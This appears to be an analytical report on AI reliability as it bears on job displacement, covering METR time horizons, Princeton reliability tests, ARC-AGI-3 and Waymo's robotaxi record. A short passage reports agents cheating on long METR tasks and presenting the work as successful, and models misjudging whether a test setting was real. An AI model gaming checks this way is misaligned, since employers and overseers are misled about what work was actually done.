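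Forecasts of near-term displacement depend on AI continuing to improve at its recent pace. If it does, models released since July should do far better than Fable 5's 15.8%, and Epoch should be able to hand several more of its tasks to AI during 2027. If the best automation rate were still below 25% at the end of 2027, while scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index had kept rising, AI's performance on paid work would be improving much more slowly than those forecasts require. An 80% horizon that stayed at a few minutes inside OpenAI would be further evidence of this, provided that OpenAI first separated the tasks its agents failed from the tasks nobody could have done.

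## Whether AI systems are becoming more reliable and better at unfamiliar tasks

An agent that gets each step of a job right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing a hundred steps without a mistake (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, the chance rises to 90%. Sceptics of near-term displacement can point out that an agent may look almost perfect on short tasks and still fail most long ones. People who expect displacement soon can answer that an improvement from 99% to 99.9%, which would barely show on a test of single steps, would make hundred-step jobs feasible.

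Many mistakes can be fixed, but the calculation assumes that none are. A programmer who misspells a variable name gets an error message and corrects it. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten of them, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected mistake, and the agent again finishes 90% of hundred-step jobs. Agents can therefore become much more reliable on long jobs without making fewer mistakes.

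### How reliability falls with task length

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's figures for the best public models between mid-February and mid-March 2026. These models had a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and about 1.5 hours at 80%.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of this decline in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. This could be because longer tasks have more steps, and any step can end the attempt. The 50% time horizon is then the agent's half-life. An agent with half-life *h* completes a task of length *t* with probability 2^(−*t*/*h*).

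The table compares Ord's model with a logistic curve, the kind METR fits, drawn through both of METR's spring figures.

| Success rate | Horizon if the failure rate is constant | Horizon on the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 44 seconds |

At an 80% success rate, METR's figure is less than half of what Ord's model predicts. Ord's model implies that the 80% horizon should always be about a third of the 50% horizon, but for the six recent AI models that Metavert lists, it was between about a quarter and a tenth. Agents fail on short tasks more often than they would if their failure rate were constant.

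The two 99% figures differ by a factor of 14, and neither is a measurement. METR does not report a 99% horizon because doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. If three of the 228 tasks in its set had faulty answer keys, even a perfect agent would score below 99%. Even with flawless tasks, testers would need about 300 independent successes in a row to be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time.

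Without such data, the answer depends on which curve the analyst chooses. Even the 50% figures have become more sensitive to such choices, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

The published horizons show that agents have become more reliable on tasks of a given length. Anthropic's Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had horizons of 4.9 hours at a 50% success rate and 49 minutes at 80%. An early version of Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had horizons of about 17.4 hours and 3.1 hours. Under METR's formula, these figures imply that the failure rate on one-hour tasks fell from about 23% to 9% in five months. The margins of error are wide, but the horizons lengthened at both success rates.

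However, the ratio between the two horizons hardly changed. METR says the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, so the longest tasks an agent can complete half the time are still several times longer than those it can complete 80% of the time. If the ratio stays the same, agents will become dependable at a given task some time after they first succeed at it. With horizons doubling every four months, a sixfold gap means a delay of about ten months.

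### Whether the risk changes during a task

Ord stopped assuming a constant failure rate in February 2026, after Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, whose extra parameter, *k*, describes how the risk of failure changes over time. The risk is constant if *k* is 1, falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton estimated *k* at around 0.6 for AI models and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concluded that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works. He also noted that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what the logistic curve predicts, although both fit the data about equally well. He called horizons at that level "deeply uncertain" and said much useful work requires that level of reliability.

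Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the data don't support the conclusion that an agent's risk of failure falls during a task. If it did fall, a supervisor could watch the agent closely at the start and then leave it alone. But the overall failure rate can drop steeply even when no single task becomes safer. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 50% risk of failure in each hour and the other half a 5% risk. In the first hour, 27.5% of attempts fail. By the fifth hour, most attempts at the risky tasks have already failed, so only about 8% of the remaining attempts fail in that hour.

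According to Zhao, when success follows METR's logistic curve and the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the risk of failure could also be falling, constant or rising as a task goes on. In METR's spring figures, the 80% horizon is one-eighth of the 50% horizon, so all three are possible. Ord's original idea may even be right for individual tasks, each with a different half-life.

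Zhao gave AI models a chain of small calculations. Each step multiplied the previous result by one number and added another, with both numbers taken from lists in the prompt. The first 24 steps of a 48-step task were identical to a 24-step task. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. Zhao repeated the result on new sets of problems and on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. For gpt-oss-20b, doubling the length from 48 to 96 steps lowered success on the shared steps by about 31 percentage points.

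The models did worse on steps they could otherwise do because those steps were part of a longer task. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the effect on the first model and about half of it on the second. This suggests that compounding a fixed error rate per step underestimates how often models fail at some long tasks, because the error rate may rise with length.

When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the chain as a new task, starting from the correct 24th result, its error rate fell back to about the level of a short task. A firm might similarly split long work into short pieces and check each result. This suits bookkeeping, where the accounts have to balance at the end of each day, better than legal strategy, where nobody can confirm that the first half is right until the case is over. The evidence comes from only two small models doing arithmetic, so it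 shows that an agent's error rate can rise over a long task, but not how much it rises in office work.

### Why retries fix only some failures

When an agent fails at a task, an employer may sometimes get it done by running the agent again. In METR's 2025 results for GPT-5, described earlier, the agent always solved about a third of the tasks, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

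Suppose an agent always solves 30 of 90 tasks, never solves another 30, and has a 50% chance on each attempt at the remaining 30. With one attempt at each task, it should solve about 45. With five attempts at each, it should solve about 29 of the 30 uncertain tasks, for a total of 59, and more attempts can add only one more. If it instead had an independent 50% chance on every attempt at all 90 tasks, it would solve about 87 of them with five attempts at each.

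Retries therefore help only when failure is partly random and someone can recognise the successful attempt. Tasks that an agent never solves require a change, such as supplying a missing document, a different tool or a better model. The GPT-5 figures are old, and the share of tasks in each group will be different for current models. But Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs agreed far more often than chance would predict across 26 models, so GPT-5 is not the only model that fails consistently on some tasks.

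Many jobs need an agent to succeed every time, which is harder than succeeding once in several attempts. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's data, which looked at the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding in all of four runs. That length was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, which is based on single runs. It would be four times shorter if a constant failure rate applied equally to every task. The difference is smaller because the agent tends to fail the same tasks each time, though its results still vary somewhat between runs.

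### What the Princeton tests found

Rabanser and colleagues, who include Kapoor and Narayanan, have made the most detailed attempt to measure reliability separately from success. Their 12 measures cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They define safety as how often agents break rules and how much harm results. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, ending with the generation of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

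The tests used τ-bench, the customer-service simulation mentioned earlier, and GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks that require browsing the web and handling files. The researchers repeated each task, reworded its instructions in five ways and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. They also changed data formats, for example by giving flight times as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

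Over 24 months, success rates rose substantially while overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The average hides large differences:

- Agents recovered well from tool failures and changes of data format. Rewording the instructions still caused trouble, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can send an agent on an entirely different search.
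- Consistency remained modest, even though the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in models' output where they could. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they know more ways to attempt a task.
- Recent models were better at estimating their overall success rate. On GAIA, they had not become noticeably better at telling which of their answers were wrong, and some of the newest were worse.
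- Recent models broke fewer rules. The most common violation in customer service was getting an amount of money wrong, such as a charge or a refund.

GPT-5.5 had a success rate of 62.8% on one benchmark and 79.5% on the other, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. It scored 0.95 and 0.97 for robustness, but 0.61 and 0.84 for consistency. Since robustness is already near its maximum, further progress has to come from greater consistency and better predictions of when the agent is likely to be wrong.

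These results support the sceptics' claim that higher scores do not automatically make agents dependable. They are weaker evidence that agents have become no more useful, because the researchers' measure gives full marks for consistency to an agent that always fails. A better agent that succeeds in three runs out of five scores only 0.04. A new model can therefore be more useful but less consistent than an older one. Employers also need to know what share of tasks an agent gets right in every run, which can rise quickly while average consistency barely changes.

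In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier draft of their study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say one way they could be wrong is that reliability may stop mattering once success rates are high enough. They reply that unsupervised, high-stakes work requires success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they do not think agents based on language models are on track to reach them. For a company processing 10,000 refunds a day, that means between ten errors a day and one every ten days. The threshold is reasonable for an agent running an industrial plant, but many office tasks have lower stakes, and some employers will accept more errors.

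Reliability may also be improving fast, though more slowly than success rates. If the trend in the researchers' reliability scores continued linearly, agents would reach 100% in about three years. The researchers doubt that it will, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. METR's data partly support both views. The failure rate on one-hour tasks fell by more than half in five months, but if it keeps falling by the same proportion every five months, getting from 9% to 0.1% would take about another two years.

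*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review published in September, adopts the four Princeton dimensions. For systems that act on the world or keep a memory, it adds recoverability (recovery after something has gone wrong) and governability (control over the system). The review does not repeat the experiments. It warns that rankings of agents vary with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge, so testing on other tasks could give different results. The Princeton results also predate the models released in the autumn of 2026, which score much higher on many benchmarks.

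### Guessing and false success

A worker who admits not knowing something is easier to rely on than one who makes up an answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers a model gives divided by the number of questions it fails to answer correctly, including those it declines to answer.

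Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. If the first gives wrong answers to 60% of the other 40 and declines the rest, it gets 24 wrong and declines 16, so more than a quarter of its answers are wrong. If the second gives wrong answers to 5% of them, it gets two wrong and declines 38, so only about 3% of its answers are wrong. The second model's answers therefore need far less checking.

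A model that declined every question would have a wrong-answer rate of 0%, so buyers comparing models should also look at how many questions each one gets right.

The test is less informative about work in which a model can look things up. Mollick had Anthropic's Fable 5.2 build the website about Auden's course with a team of agents that checked its claims against the sources, and found no major errors. He thinks the remaining weaknesses are now mainly poor taste and judgment, rather than simple errors or hallucinations. Fable's first version of the site was accurate but dull, and when it first tried to make the site more enjoyable, it produced a children's game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but hadn't detected any of them itself. Fact-checking agents can't catch such problems because they don't involve false claims.

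Some agents present work as finished when they have cheated. Metavert reports that METR reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR could not settle on a time horizon. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. An employer who relies on an automated check to confirm that work is done could overestimate such an agent by a similar margin.

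Models have also misjudged whether a test setting was real, as Anthropic reported of its own models in September 2026.

### Learning unfamiliar games

If Marcus is right that neural networks do badly on cases unlike their training data, AI should struggle with games it has never seen. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests this with simple turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, then plan how to win. The games require no specialist knowledge, and people can solve all of them.

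Every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark launched (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% (ARC Prize, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). By early September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9%.

That figure depends on the scaffold. With ARC Prize's standard scaffold, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes, and its best score was 62.7%. The 99.9% came from a scaffold that uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to compress long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that at the "low" reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% with the standard scaffold and 98.0% with the other.

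With the standard scaffold, the model therefore had more trouble keeping track of what it had learned than working out the games. This is relevant to jobs because sceptics argue that models cannot learn as they work. GPT-6 Astra could learn within a single game, provided that its scaffold preserved its reasoning. The games don't test whether it can accumulate knowledge in the same way over months at one firm.

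GPT-6 Astra also learned efficiently. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions each needed. With OpenAI's scaffold, the model at its maximum setting used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, so it can't have won by trying every possible move. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way.

This is strong evidence against the claim that AI can't cope with unfamiliar rules. It is also evidence that weaknesses can disappear quickly, since scores rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in about four months. Mollick describes a less artificial example, in which Fable 5.2 turned a small USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console on its first attempt. Mollick could find no public instructions for doing this, but the model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard and worked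 out the rest.

However, ARC Prize does not regard the score as proof of artificial general intelligence. The games are closed worlds with a definite goal to find, and the same action always has the same effect. A call-centre worker, by contrast, deals with people who change their minds and managers who may disagree about what a good outcome would be. Developers can also practise on the public games and build similar ones, so a high score on new games doesn't show how a model would handle an entirely different kind of task.

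The games also give clear feedback, because a player who finishes a level knows that the approach worked. Models did worse than people on the judgment tasks in METR's November tests, which gave no such feedback. Together, the results suggest that AI has become very good at discovering hidden rules when it can experiment and see what happens, but is less reliable when nobody can tell right away whether it has succeeded.

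### Controlling robots

Controlling a robot is a harder test of how AI systems handle unfamiliar conditions, because objects slip, lighting changes and a small error in position can ruin an attempt. General-purpose language models can now control robots by writing code, and in the autumn of 2026 they overtook models designed for robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 rank first and second on its Robot Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks.

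The index measures how likely one system is to outscore another on the same benchmark. For two years, the leading system's odds of beating π0, the best model of October 2024, doubled about every five months. Since September 2026, they have doubled about every five weeks. GPT-6.2 Astra's odds of beating π0 were about 100 to 1 in its favor. Playground also tracks the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. On five benchmarks, this share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August, then to 43% over the next three months.

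The second figure is more useful for judging reliability, and it shows a real improvement. It also means the best system still fails more than one attempt in five on more than half of the tasks. On the hardest tasks of RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark with real robots, the top language model fully completed only one in ten. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115 in model fees.

Playground projects that, if the pace since September continued, the leading system would complete nine in ten of these tasks within a year, taking about three minutes and costing $12 each. The cost would fall only because the system would fail less often. At the slower pace of the previous two years, it would complete about a quarter of the tasks.

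The faster projection relies on three months of data, and two models released eight days apart account for most of the jump. Playground also sells evaluations to companies that build such models, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the field.

It is unclear how much of this progress is generalisation. Models that are good at coding are usually better at controlling robots, but GPT-6.2 Astra controls them far better than its coding ability would predict. Playground suspects that AI companies have begun training their models specifically for robots, though its data can't confirm this. If so, the gains show that developers can remove a weakness quickly once they work on it, which supports Patel's argument. They are weaker evidence of whether a model can handle physical work it hasn't been trained for.

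### What better evidence would look like

The most important test for sceptics would use a large sample of requests to a real customer-service department, with the customers' odd wording left in. If an agent got 99% of the requests right on all five of five attempts, and reported low confidence on most of the rest, few people would be needed to check its work. Sceptics could then no longer argue that unreliability protects those jobs, though they could still expect firms to reorganise slowly.

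If the Princeton group tests the models released since September on the same tasks as GPT-5.5 and finds that they succeed more often but are no more consistent, people who expect job displacement soon should become less confident. Employers would have no better idea of which results to trust, so the cost of checking would fall much more slowly than benchmark scores rise.

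## How far robotaxis drive without human help

Robotaxis are the clearest case so far of companies removing the worker from a job where one mistake can kill someone. The cars still make mistakes and need help from people. Their record is useful for testing both the sceptics' claim that rare situations hold automation back and the opposing claim that companies will automate before the systems are perfect.

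### Levels of automation and their limits

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car can steer and brake, but a person has to watch the road the whole time. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions, with someone in the driver's seat ready to take over on request. A Level 4 car needs no supervision in certain conditions, and a Level 5 car would need none anywhere. Waymo's cars are Level 4. No Level 5 car exists yet, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund.

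A shuttle that circles one campus and a taxi that serves most of Phoenix can both be Level 4. They differ in their operational design domain, which is where and in what conditions each may drive. Waymo has widened its domain quickly. It opened in three more cities in September 2026, for a total of 14 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and in October it announced nearly 250 more square miles across five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Most of the newer services are small. Bloomberg estimates that Waymo has more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco but only dozens in Denver (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*).

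Waymo's weekly rides in California fell during and just after the mid-2026 pause in freeway trips. Hubbard calculates that they averaged about 288,000 in July and August, 9% below June. They rose to a record 357,000 in September, after freeway trips had resumed.

### What happens when the car is unsure

A Level 4 vehicle has to be able to reach a safe state even if nobody answers its call. Aurora's driverless trucks, for example, would pull off the freeway, according to Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. Interiano was replying to Senator Edward Markey, who had asked seven companies about their remote staff. Waymo's reply to Markey and an earlier explainer, Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), describe how a request for help works:

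1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as traffic cones in an unusual pattern, and sends a question. It may ask even when it could confidently proceed, and it keeps making its own driving decisions while it waits.
2. Waymo's system passes the question to a free agent with the right certification. The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video.
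3. The agent answers, perhaps by marking the lane that the cones close. In harder cases the agent can tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path.
4. The car compares the advice with what its sensors detect, then follows, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's examples, the car put off taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.
5. The agent returns to a common pool to await a request from any car. If the car is still stuck, Waymo may send someone to drive it away.

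An answer usually takes seconds, and in most cases the car has resolved the question before it arrives.

Waymo calls its remote agents' help advice because the agents do not steer, brake or continuously watch the cars, and because the software can refuse their suggestions. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds between a car and an American centre, and 250 milliseconds for centres abroad. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers 11 feet in 250 milliseconds, which could matter a great deal if an agent were braking remotely for a child, but hardly matters when an agent is explaining a row of cones. Waymo also has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but by February 2026 it had used this only in training.

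Phil Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2026) that the distinction ignores the important question, which is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are safe together. Miller (2026), who defends remote assistance, also wants people to discuss driverless cars as a partnership with humans, and objects to treating the help as a shameful secret.

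An incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 supports Koopman's test. An empty Waymo stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent a remote agent in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, adds that five other vehicles also passed the bus, though there was no crash.

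The car's ability to reject advice gave little protection here, and the advice determined what the car did as much as direct human control would have. A car can reject a path that leads into a cyclist because it has detected the cyclist. But it requests help with a bus's signals because its own detection is uncertain, so it has no firm basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

Senator Edward J. Markey's staff cite the incident in *Remote Back Seat Operators* and ask whether the agent held an American driving licence. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need only a Philippine one. But the agent who made this mistake was in Michigan, so moving all the jobs to the United States would not have prevented it.

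### How many people support the fleet

Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, including 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area and 67 million in Los Angeles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety counted about 50 million from 2021 to 2024, so roughly four-fifths of the total were driven in the next 18 months.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote agents on duty at any time, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. In a passage that Human Progress quoted, Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, called this a surprisingly small number with big implications for Waymo's commercial prospects.

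The ratio of 3,000 cars to 70 agents makes the cars seem slightly more independent than they are, because some of them are charging, parked or under repair. Waymo's cars were driving about four million miles a week. If they averaged 15 miles an hour, about 1,600 would be moving at a typical moment, or 23 for each agent. The 70 agents are also only those on shift at one time. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes at least four full-time workers, so Waymo would need about 300 agents in all.

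Other staff clean, charge and repair the cars, guard the depots, and rescue vehicles that get stuck. Waymo told Markey that remote agents are a relatively small portion of the people supporting its fleet. Any estimate of how much labour a robotaxi saves has to include these other staff, who are not counted in the ratio of 43 to one.

By October 2026 Waymo's fleet had grown to 4,000 vehicles, and the company planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It reportedly wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). At February's ratio of agents to cars, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 470 agents on duty.

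Whether the ratio can improve depends on how often cars need help. All seven companies refused to tell Markey, and Waymo called the figure a trade secret. California's regulator publishes some data. Hubbard reports that remote staff helped Waymo's cars at 161,824 stops in the state in the third quarter of 2026. That is 4.9 per 1,000 miles, or about one every 200 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter.

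Waymo told Markey that better software had materially reduced requests per mile and that it expected further reductions. Two flat quarters are too few to refute the claim, and stops may be only a fraction of all requests. If the fleet had stopped at California's rate over the miles it drove in February, each agent on duty would have handled fewer than two stops an hour. Agents probably spend much of their time doing smaller tasks, such as checking whether a car is clean, or waiting for busier periods.

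### Whether the cars are safer than people

Waymo publishes the largest comparison with human drivers. It counts every crash involving one of its driverless cars, regardless of fault, and compares the rate per mile with that of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same counties. The human figures come from police reports. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common on busy city streets.

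| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Over 271 million miles, this means about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

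Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction for all injuries would still be about 74%.

IIHS started with the 2021 to 2024 crash reports that companies had to send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. It removed duplicates and incidents that weren't crashes on public roads, which left 736. Its researchers judged that 22% of these were serious enough for an ordinary driver to have reported them to the police. Of those serious enough to report, 64 involved Waymo's cars driving without a human.

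Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is close to Waymo's own. Counting all crashes, the cars had 76% fewer per mile than human drivers in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

More recent data from California support the same conclusion. Hubbard reports that Waymo had 201 collisions there in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second, although its cars drove 18% further. These counts include any contact, however minor.

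### Objections to the comparison

Taxi passengers might care more about how Waymo compares with a sober professional in a new car than with the average driver, who may be drunk, tired or in an old car. Waymo says nobody publishes the crash and mileage data needed to compare it with taxi drivers. It cites an insurance study covering 25 million miles, which found 90% fewer injury claims for its cars than for people driving recent models. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference between Waymo and the average driver, though the study doesn't isolate sober or professional drivers.

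Empty cars probably explain only a small part of the drop in Waymo's injury crashes. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard, which left fewer people to be hurt. But airbag crashes fell as much as injury crashes, and airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. Waymo's injury figures also include people outside the car.

The results are less reliable for places and conditions that the data barely cover. The five areas in Waymo's comparison get little snow, the human benchmark does not adjust for time of day, and Waymo still has too few freeway miles to analyse separately. Waymo also pools data from every software version it has used, so a recent decline in performance could take a while to show up.

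IIHS's main complaint is that companies must report crashes but not how far their cars drive. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other company. IIHS president David Harkey said the current system was not good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion.

Deaths are still too rare to compare. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year and about 40,000 people die on the roads, which is one death per 80 million miles. At that rate, 271 million miles would produce between three and four deaths, so even a record of no deaths would only just be distinguishable from luck. The national average also includes rural roads and freeways that hardly resemble Waymo's routes. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets, but it does not yet establish how many lives they save.

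### Failures and whether the fixes held

A robotaxi with a low crash rate can still be brittle, repeatedly mishandling one kind of situation. School buses are the best-documented example. One incident led NHTSA to open an investigation in October 2025. A Waymo approached a stopped bus from a side street and at first waited, but then drove around the front of the bus and past its extended stop arm, close to students who were getting off.

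Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed school buses in Austin at least 19 times between the start of the school year and late January 2026. Waymo said that none of these incidents involved a collision and that its cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters every week.

Waymo finished installing a software fix on 17 November 2025 and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December. The Austin incident with the remote agent came two months after the fix, and investigators examined another on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. It said most of the incidents it identified came after the fix (Reuters, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles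 over school bus safety violations*).

Waymo's software fix did not end the school-bus incidents, but it may have made them less frequent. The period after the fix was longer and the fleet was growing, so most incidents could fall in that period even if the rate per mile went down. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The new inquiry is not a finding against the company.

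The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 showed that robotaxis can also run into trouble when too many need human help at once. Waymo's cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. However, they made so many requests that a backlog formed and some cars waited too long for an answer, according to a Waymo statement quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Some robotaxis blocked others.

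Average rates of remote assistance don't show how robotaxis will cope with a citywide power cut, when many cars may need help at once. Suppose 1,000 cars request help within the same minute, and 70 agents need 30 seconds for each request. The last car waits about seven minutes, possibly in the middle of a junction. Human drivers make mistakes too, but they don't all depend on the same few agents during a power cut. A lasting fix would need cars that request help less often in an outage or more agents in reserve. It is unclear whether Waymo's fleet would now cope with another citywide power cut.

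Urgent events raise a similar problem even for a single car. After a shooting in Austin in March 2026, Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) pointed out that remote supervision has limits when a vehicle or the public needs immediate intervention.

The collision with a child in Santa Monica is harder to classify. On 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car near her school and ran into the road between two stopped vehicles. An empty Waymo, travelling at 17 miles an hour in a 25-mile-an-hour zone, braked but hit her. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. The NTSB had not determined a cause when it published its preliminary account in March (*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian*, 2026).

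An attentive human driver might also have hit the girl, perhaps at a higher speed, but a cautious one might have noticed the queue of parents dropping off children and slowed to a crawl. Until investigators decide which of these drivers is the right comparison, nobody can say whether the robotaxi had a fault to fix or whether any fix has worked.

### Tesla and the Chinese operators

Tesla has run a robotaxi service in Austin since June 2025, with closer supervision than Waymo's. Most of its cars still had a safety worker in the front passenger seat in spring 2026, according to techyes' *Robotaxi remote assistance markey investigation waymo tesla*. Tesla's letter to Senator Markey acknowledged that remote staff may take direct control as a last resort. They can take over only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and can drive it at up to 10 miles an hour.

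This arrangement is sensible for a young service, but a ride with a safety worker on board saves little labour and is weaker evidence of autonomy than a ride without one. Tesla's safety is also harder to judge. Waymo and Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, told Markey that they do not ask NHTSA to keep their crash descriptions confidential, and Waymo said that some other companies do. Tesla withheld several answers from Markey as trade secrets. Outsiders cannot repeat IIHS's calculation for Tesla's cars without the company's driverless mileage.

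In China, companies including Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide carry passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. NHTSA's reporting order does not cover driving there, so IIHS's method cannot show whether their cars are as safe as Waymo's. Waymo implies in its letter that some Chinese and American companies use remote driving, but a competitor's remark is poor evidence of how much they rely on it. The safety record described here covers only Waymo, so it is weak evidence about robotaxis in general.

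### What driving shows about the last errors

Sceptics often cite driving as proof that the last few errors take longest to remove, and the forecasts of the 2010s support them. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. In 2016 Ford announced that it would put fully autonomous cars into ride-hailing service by 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year.

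Robotaxis took many years to get from convincing demonstrations to public service. Google's project, which became Waymo, began in 2009 but did not offer driverless rides to the general public until 2020, and then only in Phoenix. It reached San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023.

Waymo has expanded quickly since 2023 without removing every error. Its cars kept passing stopped school buses while the company entered new cities. The remaining errors were tolerable because Waymo restricted where the cars drove, people could help the cars when needed, and the cars otherwise drove well enough for regulators to let the service continue. Waymo spent more than a decade on development, but about 80% of its driverless miles came in a year and a half.

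Robotaxi services still face limits on growth after removing the driver, because new cars cost money, new areas need permission, and each car can carry only one party at a time. Waymo's record month in California was only 8% above its previous weekly peak, set in April, though it was 50% above the same month in 2025. The four million miles Waymo drove each week in February were less than 0.01% of all American driving.

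Office agents don't require new vehicles, and many of their errors are easy to reverse, so employers may accept less reliability. But a car that can't handle a situation can often stop, whereas a general-purpose agent may not detect that it is failing. Driving is therefore good evidence that rare situations can delay a high-stakes service for many years, but it gives little reason to think every occupation will take as long. It is also evidence against the idea that firms wait to deploy a system until its last errors are gone.

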